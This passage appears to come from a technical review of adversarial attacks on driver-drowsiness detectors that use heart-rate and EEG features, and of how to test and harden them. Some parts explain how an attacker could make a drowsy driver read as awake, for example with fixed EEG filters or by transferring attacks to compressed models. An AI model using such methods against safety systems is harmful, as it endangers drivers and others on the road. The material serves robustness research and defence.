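where 0.043 is the average squared change of a chosen feature. If each scaled feature has a standard deviation of 0.2, two unrelated windows are typically about 1.2 apart. One round would therefore carry a window more than half the distance to a random other window.

A support vector machine's wide margin gives little protection against a move of that size. When the classes overlap, as they do here, training also has to let some windows lie inside the margin or on the wrong side. The common Gaussian kernel adds a further weakness. Its score is

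$$s(x)=\sum_i a_i\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b,$$

where the $x_i$ are support vectors, the $a_i$ are their signed weights and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Far from all the support vectors, the sum approaches zero and only the constant $b$ remains. A2PM can produce combinations of SDNN, SDSD and SD2/SD1 that no heartbeat series has, and these may lie far from the training data. If $b$ is on the awake side, the attacker only has to move the window far enough away. If it is on the drowsy side, the same move fails. A tester can check this by giving the model a few absurd rows and noting the label.

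A nearest-neighbours model classifies an altered window by the training windows closest to it. If 30% of the training windows in that region are labelled awake and the model takes a majority vote among five neighbours, the altered window has a 16% chance of being classified as awake. An attacker with 30 independent attempts would almost always succeed at least once.

In a boosted-tree model, a large change to a feature can have the same effect as a small one, because the trees only test whether features are above or below thresholds. For example, a model might have three one-question trees. The first adds 0.4 to the drowsiness score if SDNN is above 72 ms and subtracts 0.4 otherwise. The second does the same with 0.3 for a heart rate below 66, and the third with 0.2 for an SDSD above 31 ms. A window with an SDNN of 73 ms, a heart rate of 65.5 and an SDSD of 40 ms scores 0.9, so the model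 calls it drowsy. Lowering SDNN to either 70 ms or 30 ms reduces the score to 0.1, whereas a linear model's score would keep falling as SDNN fell. This may be why a boosted-tree model was less affected by large random changes than the support vector machines were.

In the same example, a well-aimed attack that lowers SDNN by only 1 ms and raises heart rate by only half a beat per minute gives a score of −0.5, so the model classifies the driver as awake. Tree models may therefore look robust to crude changes but not to precise ones.

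### Doubts about the ranking

The four models in the table each used a different window length. A shorter window gives noisier features but more training examples, so the 90-second XGBoost model's result may come from its window length rather than its tree-based algorithm. The study's results suggest this, because XGBoost with 150-second windows had almost the same score on clean data but fell below 60% under attack.

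The differences in clean scores are also too small to interpret. At 150 seconds, the support vector machine leads XGBoost by 4.3 points, but the margin of error for that difference is roughly 12 points. The true margin is wider because the windows overlap and come from the same few people. The paper reports no confidence intervals and uses a single random split, so another split could change the ranking, and it's unclear whether any of the models would do as well on new people.

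Highlighting the best of many scores adds a further upward bias. If the window lengths rose in steps of 30 seconds, there were 24 combinations of length and algorithm. If all 24 had the same true score and independent errors of 4 points, the best would score about 8 points too high on average. The errors here are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but probably not zero.

The attack may also have tested the model families unequally, because it searches for successful changes at random. Suppose a window's classification flips only when two particular features move the right way. With the network-test settings, this happens in 9% of rounds, so the chance of success over 30 independent rounds is 94%. If five particular features have to move the right way, the chance is 0.24% per round and 7% over 30 rounds. A2PM would usually fail to flip such a window, which would then be counted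 as robust, but a program that reads the model's thresholds could find the five changes directly.

### Attacks that read the trees

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents an attack that finds the smallest input change that alters a tree ensemble's prediction. The attack assigns a yes-or-no variable to each threshold and another variable to each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree. Linear constraints keep the threshold variables consistent (a value below 60 is also below 70) and ensure that each tree ends in exactly one leaf. A solver then searches for the smallest change that makes the leaf values add up to the other class. In the worst case, computing time grows very rapidly with the size of the model, but the solver handled the ensembles in the paper's experiments.

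One study compared boosted trees and random forests with linear models, a deep neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel on a handwritten-digit task. The tree ensembles had competitive accuracy but were consistently the most brittle, the reverse of the drowsiness result. Because the task used digits rather than heart-rate data, this finding does not show that XGBoost is the weakest choice for HRV, but it does show that boosted trees are not inherently robust. The researchers then added more than 11 million altered digits during boosting, and the resulting model was the most robust in the comparison, so the training method can matter more than the choice of model family.

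An exact search can be slow on large models. The attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from any input that already fools the model and lists the leaf it reaches in every tree. It then changes one leaf at a time, checks that some input could reach the new combination, and keeps the change if it brings the input closer to the original, correctly classified one. This lets the attack jump across regions where the model's output does not change.

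Label-only attacks can greatly overstate a tree model's robustness. In one test on a large boosted-tree digit classifier, the exact solver needed 375 seconds per image to find the smallest change that fooled the model. The leaf attack took 0.24 seconds and found changes about twice that size. Two label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and SignOPT, took longer than the leaf attack and produced changes 8 and 14 times as large as the minimum, respectively. These ratios do not apply to A2PM, which does not try to make its changes small. A tester can still run a leaf attack on an XGBoost or LightGBM drowsiness model. Such a model has two classes, and *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that most attacks of this kind are designed for two.

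A2PM is sometimes the stronger attack. In the network-intrusion test by Silva and colleagues, it lowered a boosted-tree model's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3% in 0.17 seconds. The Boundary Attack, restricted to valid categories, left accuracy at 90.1% after seven minutes. Zeroth Order Optimization, which estimates the slope of the model's score from small test changes, failed on every attempt. This would be expected where a tree's output is flat, because the estimated slope there is zero.

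A2PM probably succeeded there in large part because the data included categorical features. The table had two numerical features and two categorical ones, and switching a category counts as a distance of 2. The typical A2PM example was 2.05 away from the original, so A2PM probably switched one category and changed little else. It could not do this with HRV features, because none of them are categorical.

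### Trees and tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer family, could suit small physiological data sets. They are large neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. They use labelled rows as context to predict the label of a new row, without further training. TabPFNv2, one of the best known, accepts up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, so DROZY's few hundred windows with 18 features would fit easily.

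In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two tabular foundation models, two tree ensembles and five other neural networks under the same limits. They used CAA, which preserves relations between features, on loan, phishing and intensive-care data. The table shows how much of the targeted class some of the models recognised before and after the attack.

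| Model | Loan applications | Phishing links | Intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
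| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

XGBoost had no general advantage in this comparison. It did slightly better than the foundation models on the loan and patient data sets but worse on the phishing-link data set. The random forest held up better than XGBoost on the first two data sets and worse on the third, where it had started from a much lower score. STG, a neural network that learns which features to ignore, was the most robust model on all three. None of the data sets contains heartbeat data, and the comparison leaves out support vector machines and nearest neighbours, so it can't show how the model families rank for drowsiness detection.

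Even these figures may overstate how robust the tree models are. Trees have no gradient, so only CAA's genetic search could be used on them. Djilani and colleagues then tested the adversarial examples made for one model on the others. On the loan data, examples made for a neural network called VIME reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5%, while the direct attack had reduced it only to 27.5%, so the direct search had clearly missed many changes that work. The same VIME examples reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 10.2%, almost exactly the same as the direct attack on XGBoost had.

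Raising the number of search rounds from 50 to 200 more than halved the two foundation models' recognition rate on phishing links. The main comparison used 100 rounds, so its scores had probably not reached their lowest point.

Developers can harden foundation models, like nearest neighbours, by changing the stored examples. Djilani and colleagues replaced rows in the context with altered versions that kept their correct labels. On the loan data, this raised a foundation model's score under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%. An STG network trained on adversarial examples reached 81.5%.

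*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 data sets, with ten random seeds each. It tests contaminated training data and altered features, not evasion attacks. TabPFN had the higher average score in all nine conditions, but it also led by 0.026 on clean data (0.854 against 0.828), and most of the other gaps are about that size. In one condition with altered features, TabPFN scored higher even though its score had dropped more than XGBoost's (0.044 against 0.032). In another, the 95% interval for the difference between the models ran from −0.014 to +0.051, so it is unclear which was better. The drowsiness study reports no comparable intervals for its ranking.

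### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would train every algorithm at every window length on data from the same people, and score them all on people left out of training. The windows should end at the same moments in the recording, so that a 90-second and a 150-second model classify the same states. The test should include LightGBM as well as XGBoost, because a true advantage of boosted trees should show in both.

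The models also need comparable alarm thresholds. A model that readily classifies drivers as drowsy is harder to push to "awake", so it would look robust but raise more false alarms. The tester can set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, using only data from the training participants, and then report the false-alarm rate on the test participants alongside recall.

A comparison should allow the same changes to the heart-rate features for every model family, but the method used to search for adversarial examples has to suit the model. Simonetto and colleagues note that their genetic search, MOEVA, works on both shallow and deep models, which makes it a sensible common attack. Each family also needs a second attack that uses that family's structure.

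| Family | Additional attack | How to keep the features consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Follow the slope of the score | Recalculate SD1, SD2 and their ratio after each step |
| Nearest neighbours | Move the window towards nearby awake training windows until the vote changes | Alter the RR intervals and recompute all the features |
| XGBoost and LightGBM | Search the leaves, or solve exactly if the model is small | Look for an RR series whose features fall inside the ranges that the leaves allow |
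| Tabular foundation model | Follow the slope, with the context rows known | Recalculate the dependent features after each step |

For the tree models, the leaf search alone finds the smallest feature change that alters the prediction, ignoring physiology. If that change is large, the model has a wide margin, but if it is small, the tester still has to check whether a heart could produce it.

The tester should also try every adversarial example made for one model on all the others, and count a window as broken if any attack succeeds. A single random change to each window, without retries, is a useful control because it shows how many predictions flip without any search. The tester should repeat the attacks at several limits on the size of the change and plot recall on drowsy windows against the limit, because two models with the same recall at one limit can have very different recalls at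 half that limit.

DROZY may be too small to separate the model families. Because of the missing sessions, at most eleven people can supply drowsy windows under the reaction-time rule. If the difference in recall between two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the 95% interval for the average difference would be about ±13 points, and a real advantage of 10 points would usually go undetected. Resampling whole people instead of windows gives an interval for the actual data that accounts for this variation between people.

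A second data set would provide more data and a different setting. Wang and colleagues compared four data sets that differed in how drowsiness was caused and rated, and they blame the limited real-world performance of such models partly on a lack of good training data. Before a carmaker relies on one model family's advantage among sleep-deprived people doing a reaction test, that advantage should also appear among bored drivers in a simulator.

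## Testing drowsiness estimates from brain signals

The heart-rate attacks flipped a label from drowsy to awake. Some EEG systems instead give a continuous drowsiness estimate, so an attacker has to shift the estimate by a chosen amount. Meng, Lin and colleagues tried this on EEG recordings of drivers in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019). (A BCI, or brain-computer interface, passes brain signals to a computer.) Nobody seems to have published another attack on EEG drowsiness data since, so newer evidence has to come from other EEG tasks.

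### The drivers and the models

The recordings came from 16 people in a real car on a motion platform, surrounded by a virtual scene. According to *Driver Drowsiness Estimation from EEG Signals Using Online Weighted Adaptation Regularization* (2017), they drove along a straight, empty highway at a fixed 100 km/h for 60 to 90 minutes, in the afternoon, when people tend to get sleepy. The experimenters measured each driver's response times to disturbances and converted them into a drowsiness index.

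One recording was faulty, which left 15 drivers with about 1,000 samples each. Meng and colleagues computed the average theta power (4 to 7 Hz) and alpha power (7 to 13 Hz) at each electrode and trained two models to predict the index. One was ridge regression, a weighted sum of the features with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The other was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each. In the stricter of two tests, they trained the model on 14 drivers and attacked it on the remaining one, leaving out each driver in turn. They repeated the experiments on a second data set, in which 17 people took the psychomotor vigilance task and the models predicted their reaction times.

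### Finding the smallest change that works

The attack looks for the altered input $x'$ that is closest to the original $x$ but raises the model's output $g$ by a chosen amount $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x')-y\ge t,$$

where $y$ is the true drowsiness index. The distance, which the study calls distortion, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In practice, both of the study's methods replace $y$ with the model's own output $g(x)$. An attack therefore succeeds if it moves the estimate by $t$, whether or not the estimate was right to begin with.

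For a model that is linear in the inputs the attacker can change, with weights $w$, the answer is a formula:

$$\delta=\frac{t\,w}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}.$$

Suppose a model has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.1, and an attacker wants to raise the output by 0.2. The smallest change that does this adds 0.385 to the first input and subtracts 0.077 from the second, a distance of 0.39. Most of the change is to the first input because its weight is larger in magnitude.

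A neural network has no such formula, so CW-R, an adaptation of the Carlini-Wagner attack on classifiers, searches for the answer. It minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2+c\cdot\max\{g(x)+t-g(x'),\,0\}.$$

The second term is the remaining distance to the target, and it is zero once the attack reaches it. A small $c$ keeps the search close to the original input but may keep it from ever reaching the target, while a large $c$ changes the input more than necessary. CW-R therefore tries nine values of $c$, halving the range each time, and keeps the successful input closest to the original. It also writes each input as $\tfrac12(\tanh\omega+1)$ and searches over $\omega$, which keeps every value between 0 and 1.

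IFGSM-R is a faster method that, like PGD, repeats the fast gradient sign step:

$$x'_{m+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_m-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla \ell(x'_m)\big)\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the remaining distance to the target, $\alpha$ is the step size (0.001 here) and the clipping keeps every input within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Every input moves equally, however little it matters, so in the two-input example IFGSM-R would change both inputs by about 0.33, for a distance of 0.47.

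### Features or raw signal?

Meng and colleagues do not say whether they altered the theta and alpha powers or the recording from which they computed them. Their numbers point to the recording. IFGSM-R took 26 steps of 0.001, so no input could move by more than 0.026. With about 30 electrodes and two frequency bands, the models had some 60 features, and 60 changes of that size give a distance of at most

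$$0.026\times\sqrt{60}\approx0.20.$$

The average distances reported for new drivers are 1.34 and 2.69. Reaching 2.69 would take at least 10,700 input values, or about 1.4 seconds of signal from 30 electrodes at 250 samples a second. The study plots its original and altered trials as waveforms.

This was probably a signal-space attack. If so, the altered features are consistent with one another, unlike many that A2PM can produce, but that doesn't mean an electrode could pick up the altered signal.

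### Results on new drivers

The table gives the results for drivers absent from the training data, with $t=0.2$.

| Change to the input | Success, ridge regression | Success, neural network | Mean estimate (ridge / network) | Mean distortion (ridge / network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.25 / 0.24 | 0 |
| CW-R | 99.97% | 100% | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.40 |
| IFGSM-R | 98.97% | 99.97% | 0.48 / 0.50 | 2.69 / 1.34 |
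| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0.25 / 0.24 | 2.80 / 1.49 |

The CW-R attack failed against ridge regression on only four or five of roughly 15,000 trials. It needed about a third as much distortion as IFGSM-R but much more computation.

The attack's target was modest. It moved the drowsiness estimate by about 0.20, close to the models' root mean squared error before the attack (0.22 for ridge regression and 0.21 for the network). Under CW-R the errors rose only to 0.30 and 0.28, because errors combine as squares ($\sqrt{0.22^2+0.20^2}\approx0.30$) and because the attack pushed the estimate towards the truth where the model had underestimated drowsiness. Average error is therefore a poor measure of this kind of attack.

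The success rate doesn't measure how often an attack changes a warning. If a car warned the driver at an index of 0.5, raising an estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 would count as a success but wouldn't trigger a warning. A tester should pick the warning threshold first, then count how many estimates the attack moves across it.

### Why the noise had no effect

The random noise had more than three times the distortion of CW-R but never succeeded, because the model has many inputs and the noise spreads equally over all directions. Only the part of a perturbation along the direction the model responds to can shift the estimate much. With $n$ inputs and a total distortion $D$, the part of the noise along any one direction is typically $D/\sqrt n$. For 10,700 inputs and a distortion of 2.80, that is 0.027, or 3% of the 0.87 that CW-R needed on average. A model can therefore show no measurable loss under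 random noise and still fail under attack almost every time.

The noise was also an easy test for the models. If Meng and colleagues added it at 250 samples a second, its energy was spread evenly from 0 to 125 Hz, and only about 7% fell in the theta and alpha bands that the models used. In their reaction-time data, the energy of the deliberate perturbations was concentrated between 3 and 10 Hz. A fairer control would confine the noise to the bands the models used.

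Noise alone can make EEG models less accurate. In a 2026 experiment on emotion recognition, described below, it cut one model's balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) from 78% to 61%, while the deliberate attack cut it to 29%.

### Lowering the estimate is a different task

Meng and colleagues describe the danger as an attack that lowers the drowsiness estimate for a drowsy driver, but their experiment raised the estimate. They note in a footnote that the same method can also lower it, and for a linear model attacked through its features, reversing the change to the features lowers the estimate by the same amount.

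An attacker who alters the raw signal can raise the power of a brain rhythm slightly more than they can lower it, because power depends on the square of the amplitude. For example, a rhythm with an amplitude of 10 µV has a power of 100 in squared units. Adding a 2 µV wave exactly in step with it raises the power by 44 units to 144, while adding the same wave exactly out of step lowers it by 36 units to 64. The attacker also can never push power below zero.

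Timing matters more, because an attacker who doesn't know the phase of the rhythm will sometimes be in step with it and sometimes out of step. An unsynchronised wave can therefore only add power on average, and the 2 µV wave raises the average to 104. Such a wave could still lower a drowsiness estimate if the model gives a negative weight to some band at some electrode, which is likely with 60 correlated features. It would have to be much stronger than a synchronised wave, though.

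*EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) lists the same obstacle among the reasons such attacks were mostly theoretical. The attacker needs the complete trial and its exact starting time before computing the perturbation, which must differ for every channel and trial. In a moving car, the brain signal has already reached the classifier by the time the trial is complete, unless the attacker can delay it.

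An attacker can get around this in two ways. The first is to add a fixed perturbation, like SCAR's for the ECG. Wu and colleagues describe how an attacker can compute one from training data alone, though it is less effective than a perturbation tailored to each signal. The second is to apply a fixed filter, as in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024). A filter scales the existing signal, so the attacker can reduce the power of a rhythm without knowing its phase. The filter looks more useful for hiding drowsiness, but nobody has reported trying it on drowsiness data.

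The study's evidence on transfer is narrower than its evidence on direct attacks. Examples made for either the neural network or ridge regression also shifted the other model's output, though less than a direct attack did. Meng and colleagues show this only for the reaction-time data, with models trained and tested on the same person. It remains untested whether an attack made for one driving model would work on another for a new driver.

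### Attacks through a public encoder

Since 2019, developers have begun to build EEG models on public encoders. An encoder is a large network, trained in advance on many people's recordings, that turns a stretch of EEG into a list of numbers. A developer adds a small classifier on top and keeps the finished model private. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, asked whether an attacker who has only the public encoder can fool a private model without ever querying it. The attack works as follows:

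1. The attacker collects some labelled recordings of the same task, usually 20 per class, and runs them through the encoder.
2. The program rescales the encoder's outputs so that directions in which recordings of the same class differ widely count for less. Twenty recordings give poor estimates of this variation, so it first moves each estimate 40% of the way towards the average.
3. It averages the rescaled outputs of each class into a prototype, a typical point for that class.
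4. For the recording under attack, it computes the similarity to each prototype and works backwards through the encoder to find how each signal sample affects that similarity. It then moves every sample by a tenth of a standard deviation, away from the true class and towards the others.

Cong and colleagues tried this with three general-purpose encoders on imagined movements, emotions and epileptic seizures. Average accuracy fell from 65.6% to 41.4%, while random noise lowered it only to 63.7%.

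The damage depended on how the developer had used the encoder. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 31.8 points when the developer had trained only a final layer, and by 14.0 points when the developer had retrained the whole network. Seizure detection is the task closest in form to drowsiness detection because it has two classes, and its results on new patients varied widely. One model with only a new final layer fell from 65% to 7%, far below chance, while a fully retrained one fell from 59% to 53%.

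The attacker can use labelled recordings from outside the victim's experiment. When the recordings came from one outside person and were made with different equipment, the attack still lowered the imagined-movement models' scores by 16.7 points on average.

An attacker could in principle use this route against a drowsiness model. *CBraMod* (2024), which presents one of the three encoders, tests it on vigilance estimation, among other tasks, using a public driving data set called SEED-VIG. A developer could build a drowsiness model on that encoder, and an attacker could take labelled alert and drowsy recordings from the same data set. The attacker would also need to know the true class of each recording under attack, but someone who wants to hide drowsiness can treat every recording as drowsy. It is unknown how much the attack would change the drowsiness estimate.

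### Different networks and smaller ones

A headband or a car has less computing power than a laboratory, so developers shrink the networks that run on them. They may prune a network, which means deleting its smallest weights, or store its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether shrinking a network changes its robustness, using recordings of nine people who imagined four kinds of movement. They attacked standardised signals with several very small limits on the size of the changes, from 0.001 to 0.01. The table gives the results at 0.005.

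| Network | Version | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| EEGNet | Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet | 70% of the weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit | 57.7% | 42.4% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit | 57.6% | 42.1% |

Removing weights from a network gave no protection as long as the network still worked. The version with 70% of its weights removed lost only two points of accuracy under attack, but its accuracy across the four classes was at chance level before the attack.

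Rehman and Shafique also made attacks on one version and tried them on another. They measured how much of the direct attack's effect survived:

$$TE=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{direct}}}.$$

Attacks transferred between the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of EEGNet kept over 99% of their effect. With half the weights removed, they kept 93 to 96%. If drowsiness models behave the same way, an attacker who finds the full-size model on a developer's website could attack the smaller version in a headband almost as well.

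ShallowConvNet looks much more robust than EEGNet at a limit of 0.005, but the difference disappears at a larger limit. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked both types of network on data from the same competition with a limit of 0.05, and accuracy fell to 16% for EEGNet and 17% for the shallow network. They prepared the data differently, so the limits are not exactly comparable. Still, a ranking of EEG models at a single limit is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

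Transfer between different types of network is less predictable. On a task in which people watched flashed pictures, Zhang and Wu's EEGNet had a clean accuracy of 82%. Adversarial examples made for a deeper network lowered it to 28%, but those made for a shallow network lowered it only to 68%. EEGNet's perturbations were concentrated between 3 and 5 Hz, while the shallow network's were spread over nearly all frequencies. A tester who sees little effect from one substitute model should try others before concluding that a private model is safe from transfer.

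### A robustness claim that is too good

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report that a lightweight network averaged 99.97% accuracy under attack. The network classifies spectrograms, images of how the power at each frequency changes over time, into four classes.

| Network | Clean | "After attack" | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
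| SleepEEGNet | 24.9% | 1.4% | 44.7% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| EEGNet | 42.4% | 5.3% | 50.8% | 34.4% | 31.4% |
| DeepConvNet | 47.7% | 6.2% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Lightweight network | 88.2% | 73.0% | 100% | 99.99% | 99.94% |

The last column alone shows that the attack was too weak. Chowdhury and Hossain scaled every pixel to between 0 and 1, so with a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. All the images are then identical, and if the four classes are equally common, no classifier can get more than 25% of them right. The true worst-case accuracy at that limit is therefore at most 25%, but the attack did not find the changes that would lower accuracy that far.

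It is also odd that the network did better under attack than on clean data. The paper lists adversarial training among its keywords and attributes one result to a "robust model", so the last three columns probably show networks trained on attacked images. Such training has a known problem that would explain the scores. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label, which the network can learn to use instead of the brain signal. DeepConvNet made the same jump, from 48% to 99%, which suggests that the procedure was the cause, not the lightweight design.

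Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results look unusually strong, and credit the spectrograms, uniform training and the averaging of ten models from cross-validation. The averaging raises another doubt about the results, because nine of the ten models will have trained on any given test recording unless the test recordings were kept out of all ten folds. Spectrograms did not protect the network that Zhang and Wu attacked. They computed the gradient through the spectrogram back to the raw signal and cut the network's accuracy from 74% to 20% with a perturbation limit of 0.05.

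The comparison networks were also weak. Before any attack, SleepEEGNet performed at chance and EEGNet reached 42% accuracy, well below the 57% it reached in *AERIAL* on the same public data set for imagined movements.

The next table sets out the checks that would have exposed the problem, with the results of the study that made them.

| Check | Chowdhury and Hossain | Rehman and Shafique |
|---|---|---|
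| Does the attack lower accuracy? | No, it rises from 88% to 100% | Yes, from 57% to 23% |
| Does accuracy approach the floor as the limit grows? | No, 99.94% at a limit that allows identical images | Yes |
| Is an attack with many steps at least as strong as one with a single step? | They announce a many-step attack but report only single-step results | Yes, at all four limits |
| Do more steps still lower accuracy? | Not reported | No, 10, 20 and 50 steps give the same result |
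| Do attacks made for another model beat the direct one? | Not reported | No, they are slightly weaker |

A model that passes all five checks may still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried. Only a robustness certificate can rule that out, and only for the input changes it covers.

### Running the test on drowsiness data

Two public data sets would allow a better test than the one in 2019. *LBSNet* (2026), which presents a fatigue detector, describes both. SEED-VIG contains 20,355 separate eight-second samples, recorded with 17 electrodes from 23 people in a driving simulator. Its labels come from PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are closed, with 0.35 as the threshold between alert and fatigued. SADT contains 2,022 three-second samples, recorded with 30 electrodes from 11 people, and its labels are based on reaction times.

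Closing the eyes raises alpha power by itself, so a model trained on PERCLOS may partly be detecting closed eyelids. The models are also not very accurate, even on clean data. In the *CBraMod* comparison, EEGNet's estimates on SEED-VIG had a correlation of 0.57 with the true values and an average error of 0.28. Its $R^2$ of 0.24 implies that always guessing the mean would have given an error of about 0.32. A shift of 0.2, as in the 2019 study, would be smaller than the model's average error, so a tester should try several values of $t$.

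The main test should take samples that the model correctly rates as fatigued, from people who weren't in the training data, and alter them until the fatigue estimate falls below the threshold. The attack should change the signal itself and let the software recompute any features. The controls should include noise confined to the relevant frequencies and a version of the attack made without knowledge of the exact starting time. *RobustSeiz* (2026) combines recording conditions, noise and attacks in one audit of seizure detectors, and a drowsiness test could follow the same plan. The test should also cover defences, including *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT)* (2024), which was designed for EEG models in general.

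A car would probably average its estimates over time before warning the driver, so a test should also attack the averaged output. The evidence so far suggests that averaging is a weak defence. When Zhang and Wu averaged ten brain responses to the same flashed picture, EEGNet scored 96% on clean data. Its score fell to 25% when they altered each response separately before averaging, and to 4% when they altered the average directly.

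## Training on adversarial examples

A developer whose model fails these tests can add correctly labeled adversarial examples to its training data. This is called adversarial training, and it can be done in two ways. The developer can repeatedly search for changes to each training window that worsen the model's predictions while the model learns, or add a fixed set of altered windows before training starts.

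### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $\ell$ small, where the loss measures how wrong the output is for the true label $y$. Adversarial training in the strict sense makes the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, limited to the permitted changes $\Delta$, and the outer minimum is the training. For a neural network, one training step goes like this:

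1. Take a small batch of training windows with their labels.
2. For each window, search $\Delta$ for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually with the fast gradient sign method or several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).
3. Keep the original label, so an altered drowsy window still counts as drowsy.
4. Compute the loss on the altered windows and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it.

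The next step searches afresh, because the old perturbations may no longer hurt the updated model.

The invented two-feature classifier from the first section computes $s=-0.6h+0.8v$ and reports "drowsy" if $s$ is positive. In this example, training also adjusts a constant $b$, which is added to the score and starts at zero. The drowsy window with $h=-0.5$ and $v=0.5$ scores 0.70. With a limit of 0.4 per feature, the worst perturbation moves it to $h=-0.1$ and $v=0.1$, where it scores 0.14. The usual loss for a drowsy window, $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, rises from 0.40 to 0.63. One update on the perturbed window with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to −0.62 and 0.82 and raises $b$ to 0.23. The worst-case score is then 0.38, and the worst-case loss is 0.52.

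Nearly all of that gain came from the increase in $b$, which raises the score of every window, drowsy or awake. An awake driver with a heart rate of 70.5 and an SDNN of 58 ms scored −0.14 before the update and scores 0.09 after it, so the model now gives a false alarm. Awake windows in the same batch would normally lower $b$ again, but they lower it less if the developer alters only the drowsy windows.

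Searching for adversarial examples during training takes a lot of computation. Ten steps of PGD need ten extra passes through the network for every training step, while the fast gradient sign method needs one. However, a network trained with the fast gradient sign method can learn to resist that single step and still fail against several smaller ones. Boosted trees have no gradient to follow and no weights to adjust gradually, so Kantchelian and colleagues instead gave their model new altered digits as boosting progressed.

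### One altered copy of each drowsy window

A procedure that needs less computation makes one randomly altered copy of each drowsy window, labels it "drowsy" and then fits the model as usual. It takes little more computation than ordinary training and suits trees and nearest neighbours as well as networks. Vitorino and colleagues appear to have hardened their heart-rate models in roughly this way, and the models performed better on both clean and attacked data.

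Random copies are seldom damaging. In the two-feature example, random copies within the 0.4 limit score 0.70 on average, the same as the original, and half of them are easier to classify. Fewer than 2% come within 0.1 of the worst-case score. Each copy also stays the same as the model changes, so training includes no search for the weaknesses that remain.

Such copies can still raise the attacked score, partly by changing the balance between the classes. Suppose a training set has 160 drowsy and 240 awake windows. Adding one copy of each drowsy window raises the drowsy count to 320. For a model that estimates probabilities, doubling the drowsy class doubles the odds of "drowsy", so the model now labels a window drowsy if it would previously have estimated the probability of drowsiness at above one-third. Recall rises, with or without an attack, and so do false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold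 would have the same effect.

The copies may also work as data augmentation, which means enlarging a small data set with slightly varied versions of its examples. This often helps a model trained on a few hundred windows, because it no longer fits its boundary so tightly around single points. That benefit is real, but it should show up against random noise as much as against an attack. A few extra training runs can separate the explanations:

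| Training data | What the run measures |
|---|---|
| Original windows | The starting point |
| Each drowsy window twice, unaltered | The effect of class balance |
| One random copy of every window, drowsy and awake | The effect of varied data at the old balance |
| One random copy of each drowsy window | The method itself |
| The most damaging of 1,000 random copies of each drowsy window | The effect of searching |

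If plain duplicates do as well as randomly perturbed copies, the perturbations contributed nothing. The tester should split the data before making any copies, copy only the training participants' data, and set every model's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. The tester should also train each model with several random seeds, since one lucky run could reverse the models' ranking.

### Alignment before training, for EEG

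Nobody appears to have published adversarial training for an EEG drowsiness model, so the evidence comes from other EEG tasks, mostly imagined movements and responses to flashed stimuli. In *Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared five kinds of adversarial training on three data sets. They knew of no defence designed for EEG at the time. According to Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered signals.

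Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), which Wu's group developed, tries to avoid this by first making different people's recordings more alike. Let $X_n$ be one stretch of EEG, with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. For each person separately, the software averages $X_nX_n^\top$ over the $N$ stretches and uses the result to rescale all of them:

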